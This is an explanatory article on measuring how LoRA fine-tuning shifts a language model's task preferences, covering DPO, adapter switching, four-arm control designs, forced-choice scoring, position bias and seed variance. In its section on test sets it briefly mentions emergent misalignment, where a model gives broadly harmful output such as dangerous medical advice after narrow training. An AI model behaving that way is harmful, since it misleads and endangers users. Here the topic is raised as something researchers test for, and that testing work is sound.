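# Measuring how fine-tuning shifts a language model's preferences: before-and-after profiling with LoRA adapters

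## What is compared: a model with and without its adapter

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its developers first train it on a large body of text and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is any later round of training on a smaller dataset, usually for a particular purpose, but it can also have other effects. For example, if a company tunes a model on its customer emails to get better emails, the tuned model may also prefer different tasks or give different advice on subjects the emails never covered.

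Researchers look for such changes by questioning the same model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay unchanged, so researchers can recover the earlier model by switching the adapter off. Below, "base model" means the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if its developer has already trained it as an assistant.

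### Dispositions, preferences and profiles

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model responds across many prompts. A category preference is a disposition to choose items from one category over items from another. Here, "preference" refers only to choices and implies nothing about inner experience.

A model's choice between formatting a sales table and comforting someone whose dog has died is weak evidence of its preferences, since changing the wording or order might reverse it. Pairing each of twenty spreadsheet tasks with each of twenty emotional-support tasks gives 400 comparisons, and the average probability of choosing the spreadsheet task is better evidence of the model's general preference. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a paper on how assistants take on traits from characters in their training stories, reports an average of 36% for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 before fine-tuning, which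 is a modest preference for emotional-support tasks. That average could come from a slight lean on every pair or from strong choices in both directions that partly cancel.

A profile is the set of a model's measured preferences over all the categories in a test. Ten categories give 45 pairs, so their profile has up to 45 averages, one for each pair. A shift is the change in one of these averages between two states of the model, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which two states were compared.

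### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and the answers to imitate. An optimiser adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The training data doesn't include worse answers for the model to avoid. The model can therefore acquire a preference for spreadsheets from answers that choose them outright or from texts that only imply a liking for them.

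Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a replacement for a longer procedure, in which developers fit a separate reward model to human judgements and then apply reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

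L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( p(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x) ) − ln( p(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where p is the model in training, q is a fixed reference model (normally the same model before DPO), β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training lowers the loss by raising the better answer relative to the worse one, each measured against the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round pull hardest on the weights.

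A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty lowers the training objective as the model moves away from the reference model. The divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of ln( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) over answers drawn from p, and it is zero when the two models agree. The reinforcement-learning procedure maximises average reward minus β times this divergence. DPO has no separate penalty term, but Rafailov and colleagues derive its loss from the same objective, so the reference model imposes the constraint implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also explains.

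Their derivation shows that the best possible model under the penalty is proportional to q(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ), where r is the reward. The log odds between any two answers therefore differ from the reference model's by the difference in reward divided by β. If the reference model chooses the spreadsheet task 36% of the time in a two-way choice, a reward gap of β in that task's favor raises the rate to about 60%. Real training only approximates this optimum. The penalty is also averaged over the training prompts, so it does not directly constrain the model on other prompts, which may make up most of a profile.

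### The adapter

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation as a cheaper way to get a similar result. For each weight matrix that the trainer decides to adapt, the update, in the notation of Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, is

W' = W + γBA

W is the original matrix, with one row for each output and one column for each input, and it stays frozen. A has r rows, where r is the rank of the adapter, and as many columns as W. B has as many rows as W and r columns. The constant γ scales the change; Hu and colleagues set it to α/r, with α fixed in advance. W' is the matrix that the adapted model effectively uses.

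A compresses the input to r numbers, B expands them to the full output width, and the model scales the result and adds it to W's output. With r = 16, the adapter's change to that output depends on only sixteen numbers for each input.

The saving is easy to count. *LoRA* gives the shapes of the two matrices, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) states the total as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16:

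- trained: 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters
- frozen: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 parameters

For one matrix, the trained part is about 0.8% the size of the frozen part. The share for a whole model depends on which matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. When they adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, the file to store after training shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

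An adapter's small size does not imply a small change in behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even when the full matrix had rank 12,288, and Schulman reports that LoRA performs the same as full fine-tuning on small-to-medium datasets.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model is at first identical to the base model. Any later difference between them therefore comes from training. In DPO with the base model as reference, the identical start also means that every preference pair begins with a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

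### Why the "before" state is exact

For an input x, the adapted matrix produces Wx + γBAx. Switching the adapter off drops the second term and leaves Wx, which is exactly the original computation because training never changed W. In common software this takes a single command, which Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documents as a way to run the base model. During DPO, the same switch lets one copy of the model serve as both the model in training, with its adapter on, and the reference model, with its adapter off. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* gives this as its example use. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, can also run both states in one batch, with some prompts going to the base model and others to one or more adapters, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes.

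Removing an adapter does not always restore the base model exactly. A user who wants faster answers can merge the adapter by adding γBA to W and storing the sum. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting the same product recovers W, but if the sum was stored in 16-bit precision, rounding may leave the result slightly different from W. Some trainers also update the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. In that case, the model with its adapter off no longer gives the base model's output, according to the documentation of MindNLP, a software library with its own version of these adapters.

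Some LoRA variants change the base weights before training begins. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation lists two, OLoRA and LoRA-GA. With these, switching the adapter off may not restore the original model. It is safest to load a fresh copy of the original, run the same prompts through it and the model with its adapter off, and check that the probabilities match.

### What the switch does not control for

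Suppose all of that is in order. The difference between the two states is then the work of the adapter, but an adapter carries everything its training data taught, and the trait under study is only one part of that. Any training at all may move a preference. *Story Imprinting* contains a striking case. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on stories in which characters argue about whether to put future generations or people alive today first. In the baseline version of the dataset, both positions had equally credentialed advocates. The model's probability of choosing a charity focused on the future nevertheless rose from 16.3% to 69.2%. (These runs used OpenAI's fine-tuning service rather than a LoRA set-up of the researchers' own, but nothing in the problem depends on that.)

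The form of the answer matters as well. When the same baseline models answered open questions about moral priorities in their own words, the share of future-focused answers rose only from 25.2% to 27.5%. The two tests differ in both content and form, so format alone may not explain the gap. Still, a researcher who ran only the charity test would have reported a large change in values. Fine-tuning can also disrupt the format of answers. Elsewhere in *Story Imprinting*, models trained on stories occasionally answered an ordinary chat message with narrative prose, and the researchers had to filter those answers out.

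Differences in prompt template and numerical precision can also distort the comparison. A prompt template is the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the assistant's begins. If the adapter was trained with one template and the base model is tested with another, the comparison mixes the effect of the adapter with that of the template. Precision raises the same problem because users often load large models with their weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, an option that Hugging Face describes for models with adapters. A base model at 16 bits and an adapted model at 4 bits differ in precision as well as in the adapter. Keeping the template and precision the same in every state solves both problems, but controlling for the effect of training as such requires another adapter.

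### The four-arm design

A full comparison has four arms:

- the base model, with every adapter off
- a neutral adapter, trained on matched data without the trait
- an adapter trained towards the trait
- an adapter trained against it

The most important requirement is that the neutral data match the trait data. If the trait is a liking for spreadsheets, the neutral data should cover the same tasks, at the same length and in the same format. *Story Imprinting* did this by drawing all its spreadsheet stories from one pool of dialogues and varying only the narration around them.

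The difference between the neutral adapter and the base model estimates the effect of this sort of training by itself, and the difference between either trait adapter and the neutral one estimates what the trait adds. Training an adapter against the trait is also useful because the neutral data can differ from the trait data in more than one respect. For example, stories of liking and disliking both contain emotional narration, which neutral stories lack. The liking and disliking stories differ only in which task is liked, so the adapters trained on them are the best-matched pair among the four models.

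The moral-priorities experiment shows that the choice of comparison matters a lot. In its two trait versions, advocates of one position wore or carried emblems of elite universities, while their opponents had emblems of less prestigious ones. The researchers expected the model to shift towards the position associated with the elite universities.

| Arm | Chooses the future-focused charity | Future-focused answers to open questions |
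|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 16.3% | 25.2% |
| Baseline stories | 69.2% | 27.5% |
| Elite advocates favour the future | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Elite advocates favour the present | 44.8% | 21.1% |

Compared with the untuned model, both trait arms moved towards the future in the charity test, by 55.5 and 28.5 percentage points. The second shift is in the wrong direction, because that arm's elite advocates favour the present. Compared with the baseline arm, the shifts are +2.6 and −24.4 points, both in the expected direction. Without a control, a before-and-after comparison would have got the sign of the second result wrong, even if its "before" state were exact.

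### Three test sets

Comparing the four arms separates the effect of the trait from the effect of training. How widely the trait appears in the model's answers depends instead on which questions the researchers ask.

New items from the training categories test whether the adapter has learned the preference at all. If the training data concerned spreadsheets and emotional support, the test offers spreadsheet and emotional-support tasks that were not in the data. Test items can easily overlap with the training data. In *Story Imprinting*, one training category is unexpectedly losing a job, and one test item is helping someone cope with unexpectedly losing their job. That item repeats a subject from training, though in a new form (an explicit choice instead of a story).

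Testing related but untrained categories shows whether the preference has spread beyond the trained ones. A model trained to favour spreadsheets might also favour logic puzzles over requests for comforting films and novels. Someone has to judge how closely the untrained categories are related to the trained ones. After training on stories about Latin and botany, the same researchers tested a near pair, Ancient Greek against zoology, and a more distant one, cryptography against mycology. Such judgements are more credible when the researchers make them before seeing the results, since almost any two categories look related once the model's preferences for both have shifted.

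Tests of unrelated behaviour look for changes that the training data give no reason to expect, such as harmful medical advice from the model that now favours spreadsheets. The best-known concern is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Choices between categories measure this poorly, so researchers sample free answers and measure the share that show the trait, called the elicitation rate. These tests also need the neutral adapter, because training a model to write stories may worsen its medical advice for reasons unrelated to spreadsheets.

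## How a category profile is taken from forced choices

Researchers usually measure category preferences with forced choices, in which a prompt shows the model two items and asks it to pick one. They repeat the question over many pairs, fit a score to each item and average the scores within each category. The procedure is the same before and after fine-tuning, but factors other than preference can affect the scores at several steps.

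### Writing and pairing the items

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models a choice among ten types of question, including concept explanations, relationship advice and product recommendations, with 20 questions per type. They picked 180 of the 200 questions by hand from Quora, rejecting any that were ungrammatical, unclear or very specialised. The other 20 made up the tenth type, "leisure", and were built from what models write when they are free to write anything.

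This screening matters because models respond to more than the category. In the same study, they preferred well-written questions and strongly avoided obscene ones. If the relationship questions were written worse than the explanations, a preference for good writing would look like a preference for explanations over relationship advice. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) used dilemmas about values, matched the two options in length and framing, and left out any dilemma that a law or safety rule would settle.

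Ten categories of 20 items give 18,000 pairs that cross categories. Showing each pair in two orders and four wordings takes 144,000 prompts, and a four-arm comparison needs four times as many. Smaller studies can test every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios. Wang and colleagues instead numbered the questions in each category and compared only those with the same number, which left 900 pairs. Each question was compared with nine others, one from each other category, which gives little evidence about any single question but a fair amount about a category of 20.

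### Asking the question

The most widely copied template comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They described two states of the world to the model as Option A and Option B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. One of the 500 states was "You receive a kayak." They gave the model each prompt ten times, then swapped the options and asked again. Showing every pair in both orders is called counterbalancing.

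Wording and labels can also sway an answer. If the first item is always labeled A, a habit of answering A looks the same as a habit of choosing the first item. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave the items random identifiers instead of fixed letters and showed each pair in both orders and under four wordings.

### Reading the answer

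The simplest way to measure a preference is to sample many answers and count them, but this is imprecise. With 40 answers to an evenly balanced question, the standard error is about 0.08, so a measured proportion of 0.60 is compatible with no preference.

Researchers who hold the model's weights, as anyone training a LoRA adapter does, can read the probabilities of the two letters directly. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. If z_A and z_B are the logits of the two letters, then

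P(A) / P(B) = exp( (z_A − z_B) / τ )

where τ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when low and evens them out when high. A logit gap of 1 gives A about 73% of the choices at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.5. Sampling the two states of a model at different temperatures would therefore produce a shift by itself. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoided this by working with the logit gaps themselves, in a study of choices between investments. For commercial models that hide their logits, they fell back on sampling.

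They also measured how much of the total probability falls on the permitted letters, which is a useful check after fine-tuning. If A and B together had 99% of the probability before training and have 40% after it, the ratio between them now describes an answer the model usually wouldn't give.

Reading logits after the prompt captures only an immediate answer, while a sampled answer can come after reasoning. Sampled answers need a parser, a program that extracts the choice from the reply, and a badly written parser can record choices the model didn't make. Won and colleagues at first accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, and the parser took letters from those replies too. Under a stricter rule, the model's apparent fixation on one letter for that dilemma disappeared. Since fine-tuning may change how often a model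 refuses, researchers should report the number of invalid answers for each arm.

### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo

Some studies report only win rates. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models what they would rather be like, compared every attribute with every other, and reported how often each one won. When items face different opponents, however, an item's win rate depends partly on how strong its opponents were.

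The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each item i a utility u_i, a number fitted so that differences between items predict choices:

P(i over j) = σ(u_i − u_j)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The log odds of choosing i over j are u_i − u_j, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) sets out. The fitting program searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change any prediction, so researchers usually set the average to zero.

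To allow for position bias, they add one more term:

P(first chosen) = σ(u_first − u_second + α)

A positive α favours the first item and a negative α favours the second. Wang and colleagues fitted this version with a small penalty on large utilities, because an item that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite utility. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements in chatbot answers, fits a further extension that allows ties, together with an order term. A language model offered a "no preference" answer could express indifference without picking a letter.

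Elo scores, familiar from chess, are the same utilities on a different scale, with one unit of u equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. An item 200 points above another wins about 76% of the time, and one 600 points above wins about 97%. In Wang and colleagues' data, the gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 points.

Ratings of this kind can also score categories that are only compared in groups. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an Elo rating of 16 values over 3,000 dilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for all the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the rejected one. However, two values that usually support the same actions will be hard to tell apart.

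### How position bias distorts an average

Many researchers skip the α term and average the choice probabilities over both orders. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also shrinks the measured preference. Suppose a model's utility for a spreadsheet task is 0.5 above its utility for an emotional-support task. The model chooses the spreadsheet task with probability σ(0.5 + α) when it comes first and σ(0.5 − α) when it comes second.

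| Position term α | Spreadsheet first | Spreadsheet second | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The utility gap is the same in every row. If fine-tuning lowered α from 4 to 1 and changed nothing else, the average would rise from 0.51 to 0.60, and a before-and-after comparison would wrongly show a new preference for spreadsheets. This could happen in practice because training can reduce position bias.

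These values of α are realistic. An α of 1 is about 174 Elo points, and an α of 4 is about 695. For choices between occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues measured biases of 179 points for MiniMax M2.7 and 716 for Mistral Large. The largest bias, 964 points for Llama 3.3 70B, gives the first option odds of 257 to 1 when two tasks are equally preferred. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction, compared with 417 for models that never did. The bias also depends on the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option in choices between Quora questions and the first in choices between occupational tasks.

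In theory, averaging log odds instead of probabilities solves the problem. The log odds in the two orders are 0.5 + α and 0.5 − α, which average to 0.5 for any α. This works for each pair when exact letter probabilities are available, but it fails with sampled answers when the bias is strong. At α = 4, with twenty answers sampled in each order, there is about a 44% chance that all forty pick the first item listed, which gives no evidence of which task the model prefers. Fitting many pairs jointly works better, but strong position bias still leaves little information about utilities.

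The formula also assumes that α is the same for every pair, which it may not be. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting language models that act as judges, notes that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons involving product descriptions it had written itself, and in 26% of those involving other descriptions. This lowered its measured preference for its own descriptions from 0.83 to 0.63. Across the four sets of judgements that the paper examined in this way, the two rates were nearly equal on average (42% and 41%). Such differences do not average out in a profile made of individual category pairs, so it is worth fitting α separately for each pair and checking whether the values agree.

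### Models that always give the same letter

At the extreme, a model gives the same letter in both orders whatever the options are, which Won and colleagues call position lock. Claude Opus 4.8 answered one dilemma 20 times in each order and chose B every time. Counterbalancing gave each option a probability of exactly 0.50, the same as for a model that weighs the two sides evenly.

They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas and scored each model by averaging 2·|P − 0.5| over the dilemmas. The score is 0 for a model that always splits evenly and 1 for a model that always takes the same side. A low score normally suggests that a model has no strong views, but it can also occur when the model is locked, meaning that its choices don't respond to the content. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas. Opus scored 0.34 and was locked on 11, but it scored 0.62 on the seven where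 it did respond to the content.

The index and the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986 across the nine models. The researchers point out that this is nearly true by construction, because a locked dilemma contributes almost nothing to the index. Questioning the same models under other conditions was a better test. Opus's share of locked dilemmas fell from 61% in a command-line client to 39% through the developer's direct interface, and to 22% with reasoning. DeepSeek's fell from 100% to 22% with reasoning, and its index rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues argue that the earlier readings mostly measured position, though they do not claim that the later ones are the models' true values.

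Their remedy is to count the items where the most common letter is the same in both orders, and to report the share of such items beside every average. With 20 answers in each order, an evenly balanced model would match by chance 34% of the time, or on about six of 18 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 5 matched on nine, too few to rule out chance. A before-and-after study needs this count for every arm, because an adapter that only stops the model from favoring one letter regardless of order can make a profile that looked neutral appear to show a clear preference.

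The meaning of a locked answer is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns a fixed letter into a 50–50 split, also made utilities predict unseen choices better in many models. A constant letter bias α would explain both results equally well, because it decides only the pairs whose utility gap is smaller than the bias. At α = 4, the spreadsheet task above would count as locked despite its real advantage. A locked pair is therefore best treated as unmeasured unless the letter probabilities show a gap.

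### Thurstonian utilities and the selection of pairs

Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each item's utility varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the model chooses whichever item is higher on that occasion:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) presents the two models side by side, with a logistic curve in Bradley–Terry and a normal one in Thurstone. The curves are nearly the same shape. More importantly, Mazeika and colleagues give every item its own s, so the fit can show that choices about one item are more erratic than choices about another.

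Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. They therefore select pairs as they go:

1. Compare a random set of pairs in which every item appears equally often, and fit the utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet tried, find those whose fitted means are close together and whose items have had few comparisons.
3. Ask about a batch of these, adding random pairs if there are too few.
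4. Refit and repeat.

This gave more accurate utilities than random selection for the same number of questions. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used an adaptive scheme with 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, a tenth of the possible pairs. To check a fit, researchers hold back some pairs and test whether the utilities predict the model's choices on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) set a threshold of 85% correct, which all 28 of its fits passed.

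Active selection complicates a before-and-after comparison in two ways. It over-represents close pairs, so the raw choice shares tend towards one half and only the fitted utilities are usable. And if it runs separately on each state of the model, the pairs differ before and after training. Using one list of pairs for every arm, perhaps drawn from a trial run on the base model, avoids the second problem but loses some efficiency, because pairs that were close for the base model may no longer be close after training.

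### From items to categories

The simplest score for a category is the mean utility of its items, and the difference between two such means is one entry in the profile. The uncertainty of that difference is harder to calculate, because items that were compared with each other or with the same other items have correlated errors. Wang and colleagues fitted utilities to individual tasks, then used the full covariance matrix to calculate the uncertainty of the averages for occupations and industries. Treating the tasks as independent could overstate or understate that uncertainty.

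Utilities also compress the profile, because ten categories have 45 pairwise averages but only nine independent utility differences. This loses nothing important if the preferences form a consistent scale. But if a model prefers spreadsheets to poetry and poetry to counselling, yet is indifferent between spreadsheets and counselling, a single utility for each category will misstate at least one of the three comparisons. Keeping the pairwise averages beside the utilities reveals such cases.

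### Comparing two separate fits

An item's Thurstonian utility may be 0.8 in the base model and 1.2 with the adapter on even if the model's preferences haven't changed. Doubling every μ and every s leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so a fit with free standard deviations has no natural unit, and two fits can have different units. For this reason, *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) fixes s at 1. Another solution is to standardise each set of utilities before comparing them, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

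Standardising hides any change in the overall strength of preference. For example, three items might have utilities −1, 0 and 1 before training and −2, 0 and 2 after it, with s fixed at 1 for all of them. The model now chooses the top item over the middle one 92% of the time instead of 76%, but the two sets of utilities are identical after standardising, so the measured shift is zero. Standardising can also create apparent shifts. If training raises one category of ten by a full unit and leaves the others unchanged, subtracting the new mean makes the other nine appear to fall by a tenth of a unit each. Dividing by the new standard deviation then rescales all ten.

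*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compares models with s fixed at 1 and reports a separate measure of decisiveness, the average distance of the predicted choice probabilities from one half. Fixing s keeps the strength of preference visible, but it also attributes every change in consistency to the utilities, so a model that only became more erratic would appear to have weaker preferences. Comparing the two states' predicted log odds for the same pairs also avoids the problem of units, because these log odds do not depend on the scale of either fit.

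### Tests of stability

A profile isn't very useful if rephrasing the question changes it as much as fine-tuning does. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their measurements in seven languages, with typos and altered punctuation, with different phrasings and option labels, and with long extracts from software projects placed before the questions. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

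Won and colleagues found larger effects with a different measure. Translating the dilemmas from Korean to English changed eight models' probability of choosing a given side by about 0.20 on average, from 0.15 to 0.26 depending on the model. The preferred side changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Sampling error accounts for part of these changes, but it would make two runs of 40 answers to an evenly balanced question differ by only about 0.09 on average. Adding a typical AI-agent system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) changed the probability by 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet.

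The two sets of results are compatible. Correlation ignores changes in overall strength, just as standardising does, and it can easily be high when the outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. Won and colleagues chose dilemmas without an obvious answer and measured absolute changes. Category profiles are probably closer to their case, because ordinary tasks differ much less than those outcomes do. A shift of 0.10 after fine-tuning would be smaller than the effect of translating the questions, so language and system prompt must be the same in every arm.

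Buchanan and Foster tested stability differently, by checking whether twelve models' choices obey the rules that a utility function implies. The models almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings rarely contradicted one another. They did worse when both labels described the same investment, where an unbiased model would split its probability evenly. They also did worse when a third, clearly inferior investment was added, which should not affect the preference between the other two but sometimes did. Preferences were therefore fairly stable in order but not in strength. Offering the same item twice is an easy test to add to any profile, because the log odds of the answer estimate α directly.

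Another check is to join two tasks into one option and see whether its score is close to the sum of the tasks' separate scores. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't require this, so if it holds, the scores carry some information about amounts as well as order.

### One ordering or several

Bradley–Terry scoring treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those results is counted as noise. Such cycles become rarer in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the probability of a cycle at below 1% in the largest models they tested, and Wang and colleagues found the same trend in a newer set of models.

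Chawla and colleagues tested the assumption more strictly. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of 50 items in each of four subjects: moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If every item has a single utility and the same amount of noise, a model that prefers i to j and j to k must prefer i to k at least as strongly as it prefers i to j or j to k. In nearly all cases, violations were larger than this assumption allows, and they remained when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

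This criticism applies only partly to the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering*. Each item has its own noise, so an erratic item can win close to half its comparisons and break the rule without creating a cycle. But no means and standard deviations can reproduce the cycle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman, if that cycle reflects the language model's true tendencies.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. Ordering k applies with probability π_k, and the choice then follows

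P_k(i over j) = ε_k/2 + (1 − ε_k) · σ(u_ik − u_jk)

where ε_k is the share of answers given at random. They fitted up to five orderings and tested them on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases the mixture predicted these pairs as well as a single ordering or better, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The number of orderings varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas and Gemma 4 31B only one.

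A model may show several orderings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models showed more than one ordering even for city populations, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in some orderings and forty-first in another. The researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings.

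If a model's choices come from more than one preference ordering, fine-tuning might change how often each ordering applies without changing the orderings themselves. Suppose the model chooses spreadsheets 90% of the time under one ordering and 20% under another. If the first ordering goes from governing 30% of answers to governing half, the average rises from 41% to 55%. That looks like a mild change of taste, even though both orderings are the same as before.

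### Free-text answers and judge models

A forced-choice test measures only how a model chooses between options that someone else wrote. In a free-text answer, the model can raise a third possibility, qualify its view or decline to choose, and training may change how often it does any of these. The two kinds of test can therefore give very different results, as they did in the moral-priorities experiment from *Story Imprinting*.

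When there are thousands of free-text answers, a second language model usually scores them as judge. Its mistakes affect the size of the measured shift. If a judge detects a trait in 90% of the answers that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't, a true rise from 25% to 45% appears as a rise from 30% to 46%. Constant error rates only shrink the measured shift, but fine-tuning may also alter a model's style in ways that change the judge's error rates. If false reports rose from 10% to 20% after training, a trait that stayed at 25% would appear to rise from 30% to 37.5%.

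Judges that compare two texts also have position biases. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, the share of comparisons won by the first text ranged from 11% to 92% over 27 runs. One GPT-3.5 judge chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* had every pair of texts judged in both orders for this reason. *DIAL* lists two further biases, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own writing. The second could distort adapter studies, because a judge from the same model family as the base model might favour whichever arm has changed least.

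## When a difference counts as a shift

A model's profiles before and after training will differ at least slightly in every category, and so will the profiles of two adapters trained on the same data. A difference is evidence of a shift only if it is larger than the differences that would appear without one, which depend on everything else that varies between measurements.

### Five sources of variation

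Noise from sampling answers is the easiest kind to deal with. If the model answers each of 400 pairs once in each order, sampling gives the average a standard error of at most about 0.018. Taking more samples reduces this error, and using the probabilities of the answer letters instead of sampling removes it.

The choice of items matters more than measurement error. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about spreadsheet tasks in general, but another twenty tasks might have given a different average, even if every task were measured perfectly.

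Any effect of prompt wording that is the same before and after fine-tuning cancels out of the difference. A wording can still distort the measured shift if fine-tuning has an unusually large or small effect under that wording. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave four open models a political questionnaire in ten wordings. In two of them, Gemma and Mistral, the effect of fine-tuning depended significantly on the wording. A judge model also distorts the measured shift if its errors differ before and after fine-tuning.

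The training seed is easy to overlook because a study with one adapter per arm cannot measure its effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a LoRA adapter three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of matrix A and the order of the examples. The three adapters scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. Sampling error on a test that size is about ±3.4 points, so the usual error bar would not have accounted for most of the variation. Repeating the training with different seeds overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

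One result looks very much like a change of preference. On a set of logic problems, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled "True" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "Unknown" more often. Other measures hardly changed. All three adapters almost always reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Seed variation therefore has to be measured for the preference under study, since the variation in accuracy or style may be much larger or smaller.

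An interval calculated from test items accounts only for the choice of items, so it can't show whether a difference would hold with another training seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on image tasks, reports an example. With one seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples changed the score by −0.010, with an interval of −0.020 to −0.001. That interval excludes zero, but the difference vanished when the researchers retrained with three other seeds.

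### Why 400 pairs are not 400 observations

In the 400 comparisons between spreadsheet and emotional-support tasks, each task appears twenty times. If one spreadsheet task is unusually dull, all twenty of its comparisons will be biased against it.

Suppose training changes the choice probability by different amounts for different tasks. Let the standard deviation be 0.15 across spreadsheet tasks and 0.15 across emotional-support tasks, with a further 0.10 that is specific to each pair. The variance of the average change is then

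0.15²/20 + 0.15²/20 + 0.10²/400 = 0.0023

and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.048. A researcher who treated the pairs as independent would divide the total variance of 0.055 by 400 and get a standard error of 0.012. An average change of 0.05 would then look more than four standard errors from zero when it is really about one.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calculates it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. In the example, pairs that share a task have a correlation of 0.41, so clustering by spreadsheet task alone gives a factor of 8.8. Every pair also belongs to a cluster of emotional-support comparisons, which raises the factor to about 16.5. Dividing 400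 by this factor shows that the 400 pairs carry as much information as about 24 independent ones.

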